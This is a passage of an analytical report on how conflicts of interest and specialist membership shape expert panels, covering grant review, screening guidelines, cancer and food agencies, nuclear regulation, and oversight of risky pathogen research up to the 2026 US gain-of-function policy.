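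The link between specialty and votes may also come partly from who chose the panel. A radiology society that writes a guideline will put radiologists on the panel, but the society would probably favor screening whichever members it picked, so taking a radiologist off the panel might not change the vote.

The split also doesn't show that the radiologists were wrong. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which draws many of its members from primary care, raised its starting age for routine screening from 40 to 50. The American Cancer Society chose 45 in 2015, according to *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*. In 2024 the task force moved its starting age back to 40.

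### Grant reviewers who know the work

Votes on drugs and screening show which way members leaned, but not whether they were right. A member with ties to a drug's maker may have run the drug's trials and know things about it that the others don't. The economist Danielle Li found a way to measure both bias and knowledge by studying the committees of scientists that score grant applications for NIH.

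Each committee has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. It reviews 40 to 80 applications per meeting. NIH then funds applications almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out. Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), an early draft of her study, describes data on almost 100,000 applications.

Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers cite good scientists more often, and good scientists deserve more grants, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers. If one applicant was cited by two permanent members and another by two temporary members, they should be about equally good, but the first has ties to more influential reviewers, because permanent members have more say than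 temporary ones with similar qualifications.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Researchers often apply for these grants when the work is nearly finished, and publish it even if NIH turns them down. So she matched the titles of applications to papers that the same person published soon afterward, and counted the citations those papers received.

Bias and knowledge should affect funding differently. A biased reviewer helps all nearby applicants, good and bad alike. A knowledgeable reviewer helps the good ones and hurts the weak ones, because a weak application looks better to someone who can't see its flaws. Li found both effects:

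- Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a sizeable improvement in the application's quality (a quarter of a standard deviation).
- When at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area, the link between the committee's judgment and the quality of the work was over 50% stronger.
- If committees had treated these applicants as strangers, losing both the bias and the knowledge, the quality of the research that NIH funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

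These figures come from the draft. Li's published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%.

This is the best evidence for the defenders' view that insiders are worth having despite their interests, but the margin is small and citations are a rough measure of quality. At least three-quarters of the applications, funded or not, had no citations on Li's measure. Citations also come mostly from people in the same field, so a subject that reviewers and their colleagues overrate would score well.

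Li also described a harm that her numbers don't include. She told Jessica Love, a science writer at Northwestern University's business school, that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their work and applications. As a result, people who would have challenged the insiders may never join the field.

### Close reviewers who are harsher

Li's result on bias has not held everywhere. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The team recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 15 proposals each, chosen at random from 150 on diseases related to the hormone system. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's names.

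Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, with a gap of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and the most distant. The researchers had assigned proposals at random, so the gap can't come from weaker proposals going to closer evaluators. They thought that experts notice more faults, and that the pattern did not fit evaluators protecting their own interests. The closest experts also seemed to rank the best proposals more reliably than a larger group of less expert people did, which is consistent with Li's finding about knowledge.

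The findings of the two studies can both be right. NIH reviewers know who the applicant is and may want the applicant's subject to prosper. In the experiment, nobody could favor a friend, and the proposals were short first ideas instead of full applications backed by years of preliminary results.

The experiment complicates the case against putting virologists on panels. If virologists also see more faults in work they understand, they could judge a colleague's plan to alter a virus more harshly than outsiders would, especially if they did not know whose plan it was. A vote on rules for the whole field is different because those rules would apply to the reviewer's own work, whereas turning down one proposal does the reviewer no harm and may even help a laboratory that competes with the applicant's.

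### From drugs and grants to hazards

Nobody has run a study like these on a panel that judges the hazards of its own field. The closest is Krimsky and Schwab's count of ties among the 20 people who wrote the National Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops (*Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study*, 2017). By their count, six had at least one financial conflict that the report should have disclosed but did not. They also reported conflicts held by the Academies as an institution. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group with its own position on these crops.

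Six of 20 is 30%, close to the rate of declared conflicts on the FDA's drug committees. Krimsky and Schwab's count is good evidence that disclosure failed. It is almost no evidence about whether the ties changed the report's conclusions, because they did not measure the ties' effects.

The finding from the drug studies that carries over best is that experts who know the public can see their votes may still lean toward an interest by something like 10% to 25%. There is no obvious reason why virologists would be different. But those studies looked at financial interests, and the only evidence on specialty comes from 12 guidelines. The FDA also publishes its advisory committee members' votes, and many of those members have no ties, so they can be compared with the rest. The NSABB has held too few votes for such a comparison.

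Li's finding that insiders' knowledge slightly outweighs their bias is harder to carry over, because a bad grant wastes money and a bad experiment could start an epidemic. Her draft contains a simple model that shows why this matters. A reviewer sees the quality *Q* of an application in his own area. The committee wants to fund it only if *Q* exceeds *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. The reviewer gets an additional private benefit *B* when his area wins, so he recommends the application whenever

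$$Q > U - B$$

Suppose, for illustration, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that *U* is 6. A reviewer with a bias of 2 recommends every application above 4. The committee would refuse a third of these if it could see their quality, but the average quality of all the applications he recommends is 7, still above 6, so it should follow his recommendations. It should stop doing so only if his bias exceeds 4, because the average then falls below 6.

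Now suppose the applications are experiments, and one in 1,000 of those between 4 and 6 causes an accident that subtracts 10,000 points. The average value of what the reviewer recommends falls from 7 to about 3.7. The committee should now ignore him, although his knowledge and bias have not changed. A bias that does little harm in grant review can be unacceptable when a few of the wrongly approved projects are very dangerous.

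NIH's fixed budget also limits the effect of bias. A reviewer who raises a colleague's application in the ranking lowers someone else's, so members from other areas have a reason to object. A panel judging hazards has no fixed amount of risk to allocate, so a member can approve every proposal without taking anything from the other members.

Li could check the reviewers' judgments because papers and citations appear within a few years. Reviewers and the officials who appoint them can learn from the same record. A panel judging hazards gets little such feedback, since accidents are rare and nobody learns whether a blocked experiment would have been safe.

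## Rules on who may sit and who may vote

Organizations that worry about their members' conflicts of interest have written membership rules without waiting for better evidence. Some leave the affected specialty off the panel, some let specialists speak but not vote, and some make people wait a few years after working for a company before serving. Two US designs for pathogen research use parts of these rules.

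### Leaving the specialty off the panel

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteers that judges which screening tests and other preventive care healthy people should get. No law bars specialists from joining, but by custom the members have come from primary care and prevention, including family doctors, internists, pediatricians, gynecologists and nurses. Specialists comment on drafts but do not vote. A family doctor, unlike a radiologist, has to fit mammograms in among a patient's other needs.

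In November 2009, the Task Force raised its starting age for routine mammograms to 50 and left the choice for women in their forties to each woman and her doctor. In the trials, screening cut breast cancer deaths by about 15% among women in their forties and by about the same among women in their fifties. But the disease is rarer in younger women, so doctors had to invite about 1,900 women in their forties to prevent one death, against about 1,300 in their fifties. Radiologists and cancer groups objected, and some pointed out that the panel had no radiologist or oncologist. Congress then wrote into the 2010 health law that insurers should disregard the new advice when deciding which breast screening to cover.

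It is hard to show that the custom produced the advice. In the mammography study, every guideline panel that included a radiologist recommended routine screening, which suggests that it might have. But the Task Force recommended mammograms from age 40 in both 2002 and 2024, without a radiologist either time. Prostate screening gives similar reason for doubt. The Task Force advised against the PSA blood test in 2012, despite protests from urologists. A year later, the American Urological Association dropped its support for routine testing before 55 and told doctors to discuss the harms with older men before testing them. Both groups seem to have responded to the evidence, though the generalists changed their advice more.

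Braidwood Management, a Texas company, objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs that the Task Force endorsed, and argued that the Task Force's members had not been properly appointed to hold that much power. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the government in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*. The majority reasoned that the members answer to the health secretary, who can dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. Insurers therefore still have to follow the recommendations, but the secretary, a political appointee, controls who sits on the Task Force.

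Kennedy used that control in September 2026, when he added eight members to the eight who remained on the Task Force, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy names 8 new members to preventive services task force*. The Task Force had not met for more than a year. The new members are a pediatric oncologist, two heart specialists, an internist who specializes in digestive diseases, a diagnostic radiologist, a professor at a business school, a pediatrician and a family physician. Only the last two clearly fit the old custom. The American Medical Association called the appointments "a significant departure from the Task Force's traditional membership" and asked for a strong primary care voice.

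If the new panel eventually votes on mammograms, the result would allow a rough before-and-after comparison of panels with and without the specialty. It would be a poor test, because the secretary also decides when the panel meets and new trial results may arrive in the meantime. The appointments are better evidence that the custom of keeping specialists off the Task Force was fragile. No written rule required it, so Kennedy did not have to repeal one.

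### Specialists who may speak but not vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. A working group of scientists meets in Lyon, writes the assessment and votes on it. The agency also admits *invited specialists*, people whose knowledge it wants but who have a conflict of interest. They may answer questions and join the discussion, but they may not chair a session, write the passages that interpret the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

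The best-known use of this rule came in March 2015, when a working group of 17 classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The rule denied a vote to the invited specialist, Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental advocacy group. A year earlier, Portier had chaired the committee that suggested which substances IARC should review, and its list included glyphosate. He later worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, the manufacturer. The rule did not cover the choice of substances to review, where he arguably had more influence than one vote would have given him.

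Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. This is not a clean comparison of one rule with another, because both organizations screen for conflicts and they reviewed different evidence. IARC relied on published studies and included commercial weedkiller mixtures, while EFSA also used the manufacturers' unpublished studies and focused on the pure chemical.

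IARC's changing verdict on DEHP, a chemical that makes plastic flexible, is slightly more informative. The agency downgraded DEHP in 2000, when critics were complaining about industry scientists in its working groups. In 2011, after IARC had tightened its rules, another group restored the earlier rating of possibly carcinogenic, as critics would have predicted. But a group with the old membership might have done the same, because the 2000 decision depended on a theory that DEHP causes tumors in rodents through a mechanism that does not matter in people, and later research had weakened that theory.

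IARC does not count research on a substance as a conflict of interest. It looks for scientists who have published on the subject, and asks someone unconnected with a study to write or check its summary. A member can therefore vote on a verdict that partly depends on their own results.

The American College of Chest Physicians tried a stricter rule for its 2012 guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. Clot specialists had led the earlier editions, but this time the college put a *methodologist*, an expert in weighing studies, in charge of each chapter. The college considered specialists to have an *intellectual conflict* on a question if they had published original research or held a peer-reviewed grant that bore directly on it. Those with a conflict could discuss the evidence but were supposed to stay out of the final decision on the recommendation.

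In 2008 the college told surgeons not to rely on aspirin alone to prevent clots after hip or knee replacements, and gave that advice its highest grade. In 2012 it accepted aspirin as one of several options. A critic of specialists would note that aspirin is cheap and that companies backed its rivals. But the 2012 panel had also decided to give little weight to clots that cause no symptoms and show up only on scans, which helped aspirin regardless of who voted. Methodologists were most likely to insist on that decision, so the effect of the new members can't be separated from the effect of their methods.

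The rule was also hard to enforce. Ignacio Neumann and colleagues checked the panel's anonymous votes afterwards and found low compliance. An anonymous ballot protects members from pressure by colleagues, but it also prevents the chair from seeing whether someone who should have abstained has voted.

### Waiting periods in Europe

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on hazards in food, including those from pesticides and packaging. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that EFSA and three other EU agencies were not managing conflicts of interest adequately. The same year, the chair of EFSA's management board resigned to run a research institute that food companies fund.

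EFSA adopted a stricter policy in 2017. An expert who worked for or advised a company with an interest in a panel's subject must now wait two years before joining that panel. No more than a quarter of an expert's research budget in the relevant area may come from private sources. People with disqualifying interests can still give evidence as *hearing experts*, who have no part in writing the conclusions. Shortly before the change, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 46% of EFSA's experts as having financial conflicts. It wanted the waiting period to cover ties to any food company, including those outside the panel's subject.

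A panel appointed under this policy reviewed bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings, and in 2023 cut the tolerable daily intake 20,000-fold, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. EFSA's experts had already cut the limit from 50 micrograms to 4 in 2015, under the looser rules and before the membership changed. The 2023 panel also had several hundred newer studies and used a different method to choose among them. Germany's risk assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency disputed the result.

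In each of these cases, the organization changed its members, its evidence and often its methods together, so none of the cases is good evidence that the membership rule alone changed a finding. An agency that needs an assessment could test the rule's effect by appointing two panels under different membership rules, giving both the same studies and instructions, and comparing the results.

EFSA's policy is aimed at ties to companies. Public money doesn't count toward its funding limit, so a pathogen researcher who lives on government grants would pass. If a US agency copied the policy for gain-of-function research, it would remove a few consultants to vaccine companies but keep the publicly funded researchers critics worry about.

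### The review body of July 2026

In July 2026, the U.S. government banned federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. The same policy created a category of *potential* dangerous research, meaning work that might produce one of the banned results. An agency can fund such work only after a single national body has reviewed it and recommended whether it falls outside the ban. The agency then makes the decision.

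The policy requires the body to include "officials and subject matter experts" in 13 fields, such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement, cybersecurity and public health. It does not set the number of members, the share from each field, the length of their terms or how they vote. The body is to write its own charter and criteria. It must name its members, "confirming that they have no conflicts of interest", and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. That would be more open than HHS's earlier reviews of the riskiest experiments, in which the department did not name the reviewers.

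The U.S. government promises on its web page about the policy that a "public-facing independent third-party review body" will judge research impartially. The body's independence is limited because the agencies that fund the research set it up and government officials can sit on it. Using one body for all agencies should still weaken the funder's conflict of interest, since an Agriculture Department official gains little from an NIH grant.

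People in the field will also influence which projects reach the body. Researchers first judge their own proposals, in writing. Research "has the potential" for a banned result if people with relevant scientific expertise would expect a more than trivial chance of that result. Most people with that expertise do similar work. If they underestimate the danger, a hazardous project could go ahead without reaching the national body. As a check, the body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers said their work was outside the category.

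Each institution must also have its own panel, with at least five members who know enough life science to review this work. Members must have no conflict of interest in the research under review. But the panel normally consists of the researcher's colleagues, and it writes the assessment of risks and benefits together with the researcher. The institution itself gains from winning the grant, but it risks the policy's funding penalty if it breaks the rules.

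The policy only encourages institutions to add local people, but the biosafety committees that review genetic engineering under the NIH Guidelines must include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the community. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which a Texas university approved in January under the previous federal rules, forms the special panel from the biosafety committee while "excluding community members". Other universities may do this differently, but the charter shows that an institution can leave out the outsiders required for ordinary genetic engineering when it reviews the most dangerous research.

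Outsiders can see who sits on the ordinary committees. NIH began publishing their rosters in June 2025 and expects institutions to post the minutes. Under the draft biosafety policy that NIH (2026) issued in August, institutions would keep a current roster on their own websites instead of sending one to NIH each year. The July policy has no matching requirement for the panels that review potential gain-of-function work.

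### Whether the body exists

Agencies had 90 days from 20 July to set up the national body, so the deadline was 18 October 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of research societies, counted from the policy's release on 28 July, which would make it 26 October. Agencies do not seem to have set up the body by either date. As far as the available records show, the government has not publicly named any members, so outsiders cannot tell how many would be field members.

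The most recent record is Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers with entries up to 16 November. It still included the July policy among changes to watch for, with advice that institutions keep monitoring agency guidance, and had no mention of a review body. A university compliance office would probably have noticed the creation of a body whose approval its researchers need, but it could have missed a quiet appointment. The agencies' separate deadline for guidance to institutions was 17 November, a day after the latest entry, so the list can't show whether they met it.

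According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, the suspension of work flagged as possible gain-of-function research will end once the guidance and the review body are both in place. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the work as paused. Until the review body has members, flagged projects stay stopped, including any it would have cleared.

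### A nine-seat board

The *Risky Research Review Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, to review federal funding for high-risk work. The board could approve or refuse funding, according to GAO's description of the 2025 bills, so it would be more than an advisory body. The Republican Rand Paul and the Democrat Gary Peters introduced the bill in March 2025, and a committee sent it to the full Senate that September. It had not become law by the time of the July 2026 policy. According to that policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation.

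The president would appoint nine members for up to two four-year terms:

- an executive director, whom the Senate must confirm and who must be a distinguished life scientist
- five life scientists from outside government
- two national security experts from outside government
- one biosafety expert from outside government.

Six of the nine would therefore be life scientists. The bill defines life sciences broadly enough to include an ecologist or a plant geneticist, so the six would not necessarily be the field majority that critics object to. A president could fill all six seats with people who have never handled a dangerous virus, or most of them with people who alter viruses for a living.

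Nobody could join within three years of being a federal employee. The executive director must also have stayed out of federally funded high-risk research for three years, but the other five scientists need not have, so a virologist with a current federal grant for gain-of-function work could take one of their seats. At most four members at a time could be current or former employees or subcontractors of the Defense, Homeland Security or Energy Departments, the intelligence director's office or NIH's infectious disease institute. This cap limits the influence of the agencies most involved in the research. A retired army laboratory scientist would count toward the cap, but a professor whose whole laboratory depends on a grant from the institute would not, unless the professor had also worked for it or one of the other agencies.

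The bill treats taking part in high-risk research as a "potential conflict of interest", and members must disclose present and past participation. If the director of the Office of Government Ethics finds an actual conflict, the board must manage it, for example by recusing or removing the member. The president could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to report the grounds to Congress within ten days. If the courts upheld this limit, members would have more protection than the Task Force's members have.

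Recusal would have a large effect on such a small board, as the invented members from the earlier example illustrate. Field members approve a too-dangerous proposal with probability 0.55 and a safe one with probability 0.85, while outsiders approve them with probabilities 0.35 and 0.60. Suppose the five scientists are field members, the other four behave like outsiders, everyone votes independently, and approval takes a majority of those voting.

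| Who votes | Approves a too-dangerous proposal | Approves a safe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, five of them field members | 40% | 95% |
| Only the other four, after the five recuse | 13% | 48% |
| Nine outsiders | 17% | 73% |
| Nine outsiders, whom witnesses make readier to approve safe proposals (0.70) | 17% | 90% |
| Nine outsiders, whom witnesses make readier to approve all proposals (0.70 safe, 0.45 dangerous) | 38% | 90% |

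When the five field members recuse, the remaining four reject about half of the safe proposals, partly because approval then takes three of four votes, a larger share than five of nine. If the law required five votes however many members were present, the four could never approve anything. A rule that lets field members sit but expects them to recuse on most proposals can therefore be stricter than a rule that replaces them.

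The last two rows show how role-splitting can succeed or fail. If the specialists' evidence only helps outsiders recognize safe work, the board gets nearly all the benefit of their knowledge without their bias. If the evidence makes outsiders more relaxed about everything, the board approves almost as many dangerous proposals as it would if the specialists voted. The outcome depends on who picks the witnesses, which was the subject of Osterholm's complaint about the March 2012 meeting.

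### What counts as a conflict

The July 2026 policy never defines "conflicts of interest". The phrase probably means financial conflicts, since those are what HHS checks its other advisers for. ASPR's call for applicants to the National Biodefense Science Board, where industry has reserved seats, requires candidates to "complete financial disclosures of conflicts of interest". Someone can hold a seat there because of a company job and still pass the ethics check.

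Federal ethics regulations similarly let an outside expert on an advisory committee work on general policy that affects the expert's employer, provided that it affects the employer no differently from similar institutions. Under these regulations, a virologist could help write rules for every virology laboratory in the country but could not vote on his or her own university's grant application. The new national body will do both kinds of work, judging individual projects and writing the criteria for judging them.

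A literal reading of "no conflicts" would be hard to apply. If the phrase covered professional stakes, the body could not include microbiologists who do the work under review, and it might have to exclude well-known campaigners against that work too. Retired researchers and microbiologists who work with harmless organisms would be obvious candidates. The policy's list of fields leaves room for them, but the policy does not tell the agencies to look for them.

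The difference is clearest for a candidate who is a virologist with a federal grant to alter bird flu viruses but no company money or shares.

| Rule | Could she sit? | Could she vote on bird-flu experiments like hers? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive Services Task Force, custom before 2026 | No, though she could comment on drafts | No |
| IARC | Yes | Yes, though somebody else would write or check the summaries of her studies |
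| Chest physicians' 2012 guidelines | Yes | No |
| EFSA, since 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 policy, institution's panel | Yes | Yes, except on her own projects |
| July 2026 policy, national body | Probably | Unclear, because the policy leaves "conflict" undefined |
| Risky Research Review Act | Yes, except as executive director | Only if the ethics office or the board allows it |

Of the rules in the table, only the chest physicians' rule specifies in advance that a research grant is a reason not to vote. The Senate bill comes closest among the US designs because it names participation in the research as a possible conflict, but an official would decide for each member separately. A scientist who had built a career on opposing the experiments would have nothing to disclose under that provision, although the bill separately requires members to be impartial and the board to write wider conflict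 criteria within 180 days.

Those criteria, or the national body's charter, could define a conflict of interest in a few lines by adapting the chest physicians' definition. A member would have a conflict on a proposal if they had held a grant for the same kind of experiment in the past three years, or had campaigned publicly for or against it. That member could explain the science and answer questions, but would leave before the vote. The record would have to show who left, because the chest physicians' members could vote anonymously and some apparently ignored the rule.

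## Separate agencies and panels of lay people

When a specialist leaves the room before a vote, their colleagues still vote, and the panel may still belong to the agency that funds the research. In the 1970s the United States tried stronger separations. Congress took nuclear safety and transport accident investigation away from the agencies that promoted those industries. The health department added non-scientists to the federal committee for genetic engineering, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether to allow the research there.

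### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to help private companies build nuclear power plants and to make sure the plants were safe. Mazuzan and Walker's official history of the AEC's early safety work describes a continuing effort to protect the public without rules that would slow the industry's growth.

In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, reviewed a plan for an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo and reported that nobody knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit two months later anyway and resisted releasing the report. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the panel into law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactors. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though very little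 radioactivity escaped. The experts in this case were more cautious than the agency that promoted their field, whereas critics of panels like the NSABB expect such experts to be too lenient.

The next dispute was about emergency cooling. By the late 1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, which relied on backup systems to flood the core with water if a main pipe broke. When engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small model reactor, most of the emergency water escaped through the break before it could cool the core. The AEC adopted interim rules that assumed the real systems would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged those rules at public hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted about a year and a half. Its best evidence came from engineers at the AEC's own laboratories, who doubted the calculations behind the rules. The AEC tightened the rules in December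 1973.

The hearings showed that the AEC had given the public firmer assurances than many of its own researchers would have given, but not that the cooling systems would fail. Larger tests in Idaho some years later suggested that the calculations had been cautious enough. Critics also attacked the AEC over radiation limits, the siting of plants and environmental protection, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced it as regulator. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. The NRC and a separate agency for energy research both opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

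### Whether the NRC escaped the industry's experts

The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, so at first the same people did much the same work. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to find out why. Kemeny's commission found that some of the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Only one of the 12 members of Kemeny's commission was a professor of nuclear engineering, and another was a woman who lived near the plant. The members criticized the NRC harshly and wanted Congress to restructure it, but they did not recommend closing the country's other reactors.

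A new agency also could not end the regulator's reliance on the industry's knowledge. The company that runs a plant knows it best and does most of the safety analysis, which NRC staff then check. Engineers from the industry help write the technical codes that the NRC adopts as rules.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how this dependence can go wrong. In autumn 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner argued that it could safely run longer, and the NRC let it continue until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. The NRC has no duty to promote nuclear power,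 but that separation alone did not protect its judgment.

Some supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that an agency whose only job is safety may become too strict, because the public blames it for accidents but hardly anyone blames it for plants that were never built. Congress accepted part of this argument in 2024, when it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' reviews to the minimum the law requires. The 1974 law separated regulation from promotion, but it left the president and Congress free to push the regulator toward promotion again.

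### Accident investigators

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to find the causes of transport accidents and put it inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA wrote the safety rules for aircraft and had a legal duty to promote air travel, so the board might have to blame another agency in its own department for a crash. A 1974 law took the board out of the department, and it became fully independent in April 1975.

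Two accidents involving the DC-10 airliner were the best argument for the change. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 burst open in flight near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The board recommended changing the door's lock and adding vents to the floor. The FAA left the repair to an informal arrangement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

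The National Transportation Safety Board had given good advice while it was still part of the Department of Transportation, so lack of independence was not the problem. The FAA could decline that advice, and it still can. The 1974 law that made the board independent required the transportation secretary to respond to its recommendations within 90 days, but not to adopt them.

The NTSB needs the industry's experts as much as the NRC does, but it limits their role. Airlines, manufacturers and unions send specialists to help collect the facts of an accident. They may propose conclusions, but they take no part in the board's analysis or vote. This role-splitting has held up in at least one hard case. Boeing 737s crashed in Colorado in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 157 people in total. Boeing's engineers assisted with both investigations, and the company argued that a pilot's reaction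 had probably caused the second crash. In 1999 the board concluded that the rudder had probably jammed and moved the opposite way from the pilot's command.

The investigators could check what Boeing told them against wreckage and flight recorders. A panel judging a proposed experiment has no such evidence, because the accident it worries about has not happened. The closest equivalent in pathogen research would be an independent body that investigated laboratory accidents and published its findings for panels to consult.

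### Public members on the recombinant DNA committee

After Asilomar, NIH relied on a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to write rules for joining genes from different organisms. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, described this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The molecular biologists who drafted the first rules, issued in June 1976, had too little help from specialists in infection, who would have known how unlikely the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. Fredrickson thought it was clear within six months that the rules needed revising.

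If he was right, researchers had written overly strict rules for their own field. He was not a neutral judge, because NIH paid for much of the research the rules were delaying. But his explanation is plausible, since the scientists at Asilomar had admitted the same gap in their knowledge.

The committee proposed looser rules in 1977, and most critics objected more to how NIH was making the decision than to the rules themselves. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, took a close interest, and his general counsel held another hearing in September 1978. The department received 170 letters. The rules that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and lowered the precautions for others. In return, the critics got more non-scientists on the committee, and the power to appoint its members passed from the NIH director to Califano. On 29 December 1978 the committee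 gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

Paul Berg, who had organized the Asilomar conference, was among the scientists who protested. They feared that lay people would not understand the issues, according to the National Library of Medicine. Ray Thornton, a lawyer and former congressman, later chaired the committee.

The enlarged committee still supported loosening the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. In January 1980 NIH lowered the precautions for some experiments with the weakened *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. But two years later, when the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the rules voluntary, the committee decided to keep them mandatory.

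Six people on a committee of about 25 could not have outvoted the scientists, so we can't tell much from these decisions about what lay members would have chosen alone. They may have mattered more for how people received the rules. Fredrickson wrote that the long process had removed any grounds for complaining that NIH had not consulted the public. A critic could fairly say that the public got a few seats in exchange for looser rules.

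NIH replaced the committee in 2019 because it thought the committee's reviews of human gene therapy duplicated the FDA's, according to *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. The new committee gives general advice about new technologies and does not review experiments. Hammond complained that NIH's advisers, including some of the bioethicists and social scientists who were supposed to bring an outside view, usually depended on its money. He pointed out that at least two social scientists on the new committee had government funding to work on projects that aimed to release genetically altered organisms.

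### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the third of four levels of containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, took up their cause. The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and asked the city manager to set up a review board.

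The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists, and he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also saw a problem in letting scientists "who have a self interest in experimentation" control it.

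Sullivan chose residents instead. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a nurse who was also a social worker, and a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors. None did laboratory research, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The 1977 press report *One city's concern* also listed a professor of urban planning. He was Sheldon Krimsky, who 40 years later counted the undisclosed ties on the National Academies' crop committee. The board had some medical and academic knowledge, but none of its members stood to gain from the experiments.

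It had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. The members spent the autumn studying the federal rules and questioning scientists on both sides.

In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with extra safeguards. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The board took the idea from a University of Michigan study. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, quoted Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, as saying that the rule added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule strict enough for P4 experiments and believed that no other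 site with NIH funding had adopted it. He still praised the report, and so did Wald, even though the board had decided against Wald.

Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban in February, then unanimously put the board's recommendations into law. The law prohibited experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and created a five-member city committee to oversee the work. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also went beyond the NIH rules by requiring safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' own committees.

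The Cambridge board is a clear counterexample to the assumption, common among defenders of expert panels, that frightened outsiders would stop useful research. The outsiders in the invented voting example rejected 40% of safe proposals, but the board's finding was permissive compared with a ban or a longer pause, and only slightly stricter than rules that scientists had drafted. The board is also evidence that outsiders can follow the science, since experts who disagreed with one another still thought it had done well.

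The board had advantages that a typical lay panel lacks. Its members had months to study one question, and federal rules already existed for them to endorse or adjust. Sullivan picked people he thought would be unbiased, so he probably left out the most fearful residents as well as the most enthusiastic scientists. He also limited the question to public health at P3. A board that had to decide whether scientists should move genes between species at all might have split badly. The delay also caused little trouble, at least for Harvard, because its new laboratories would not be ready before May.

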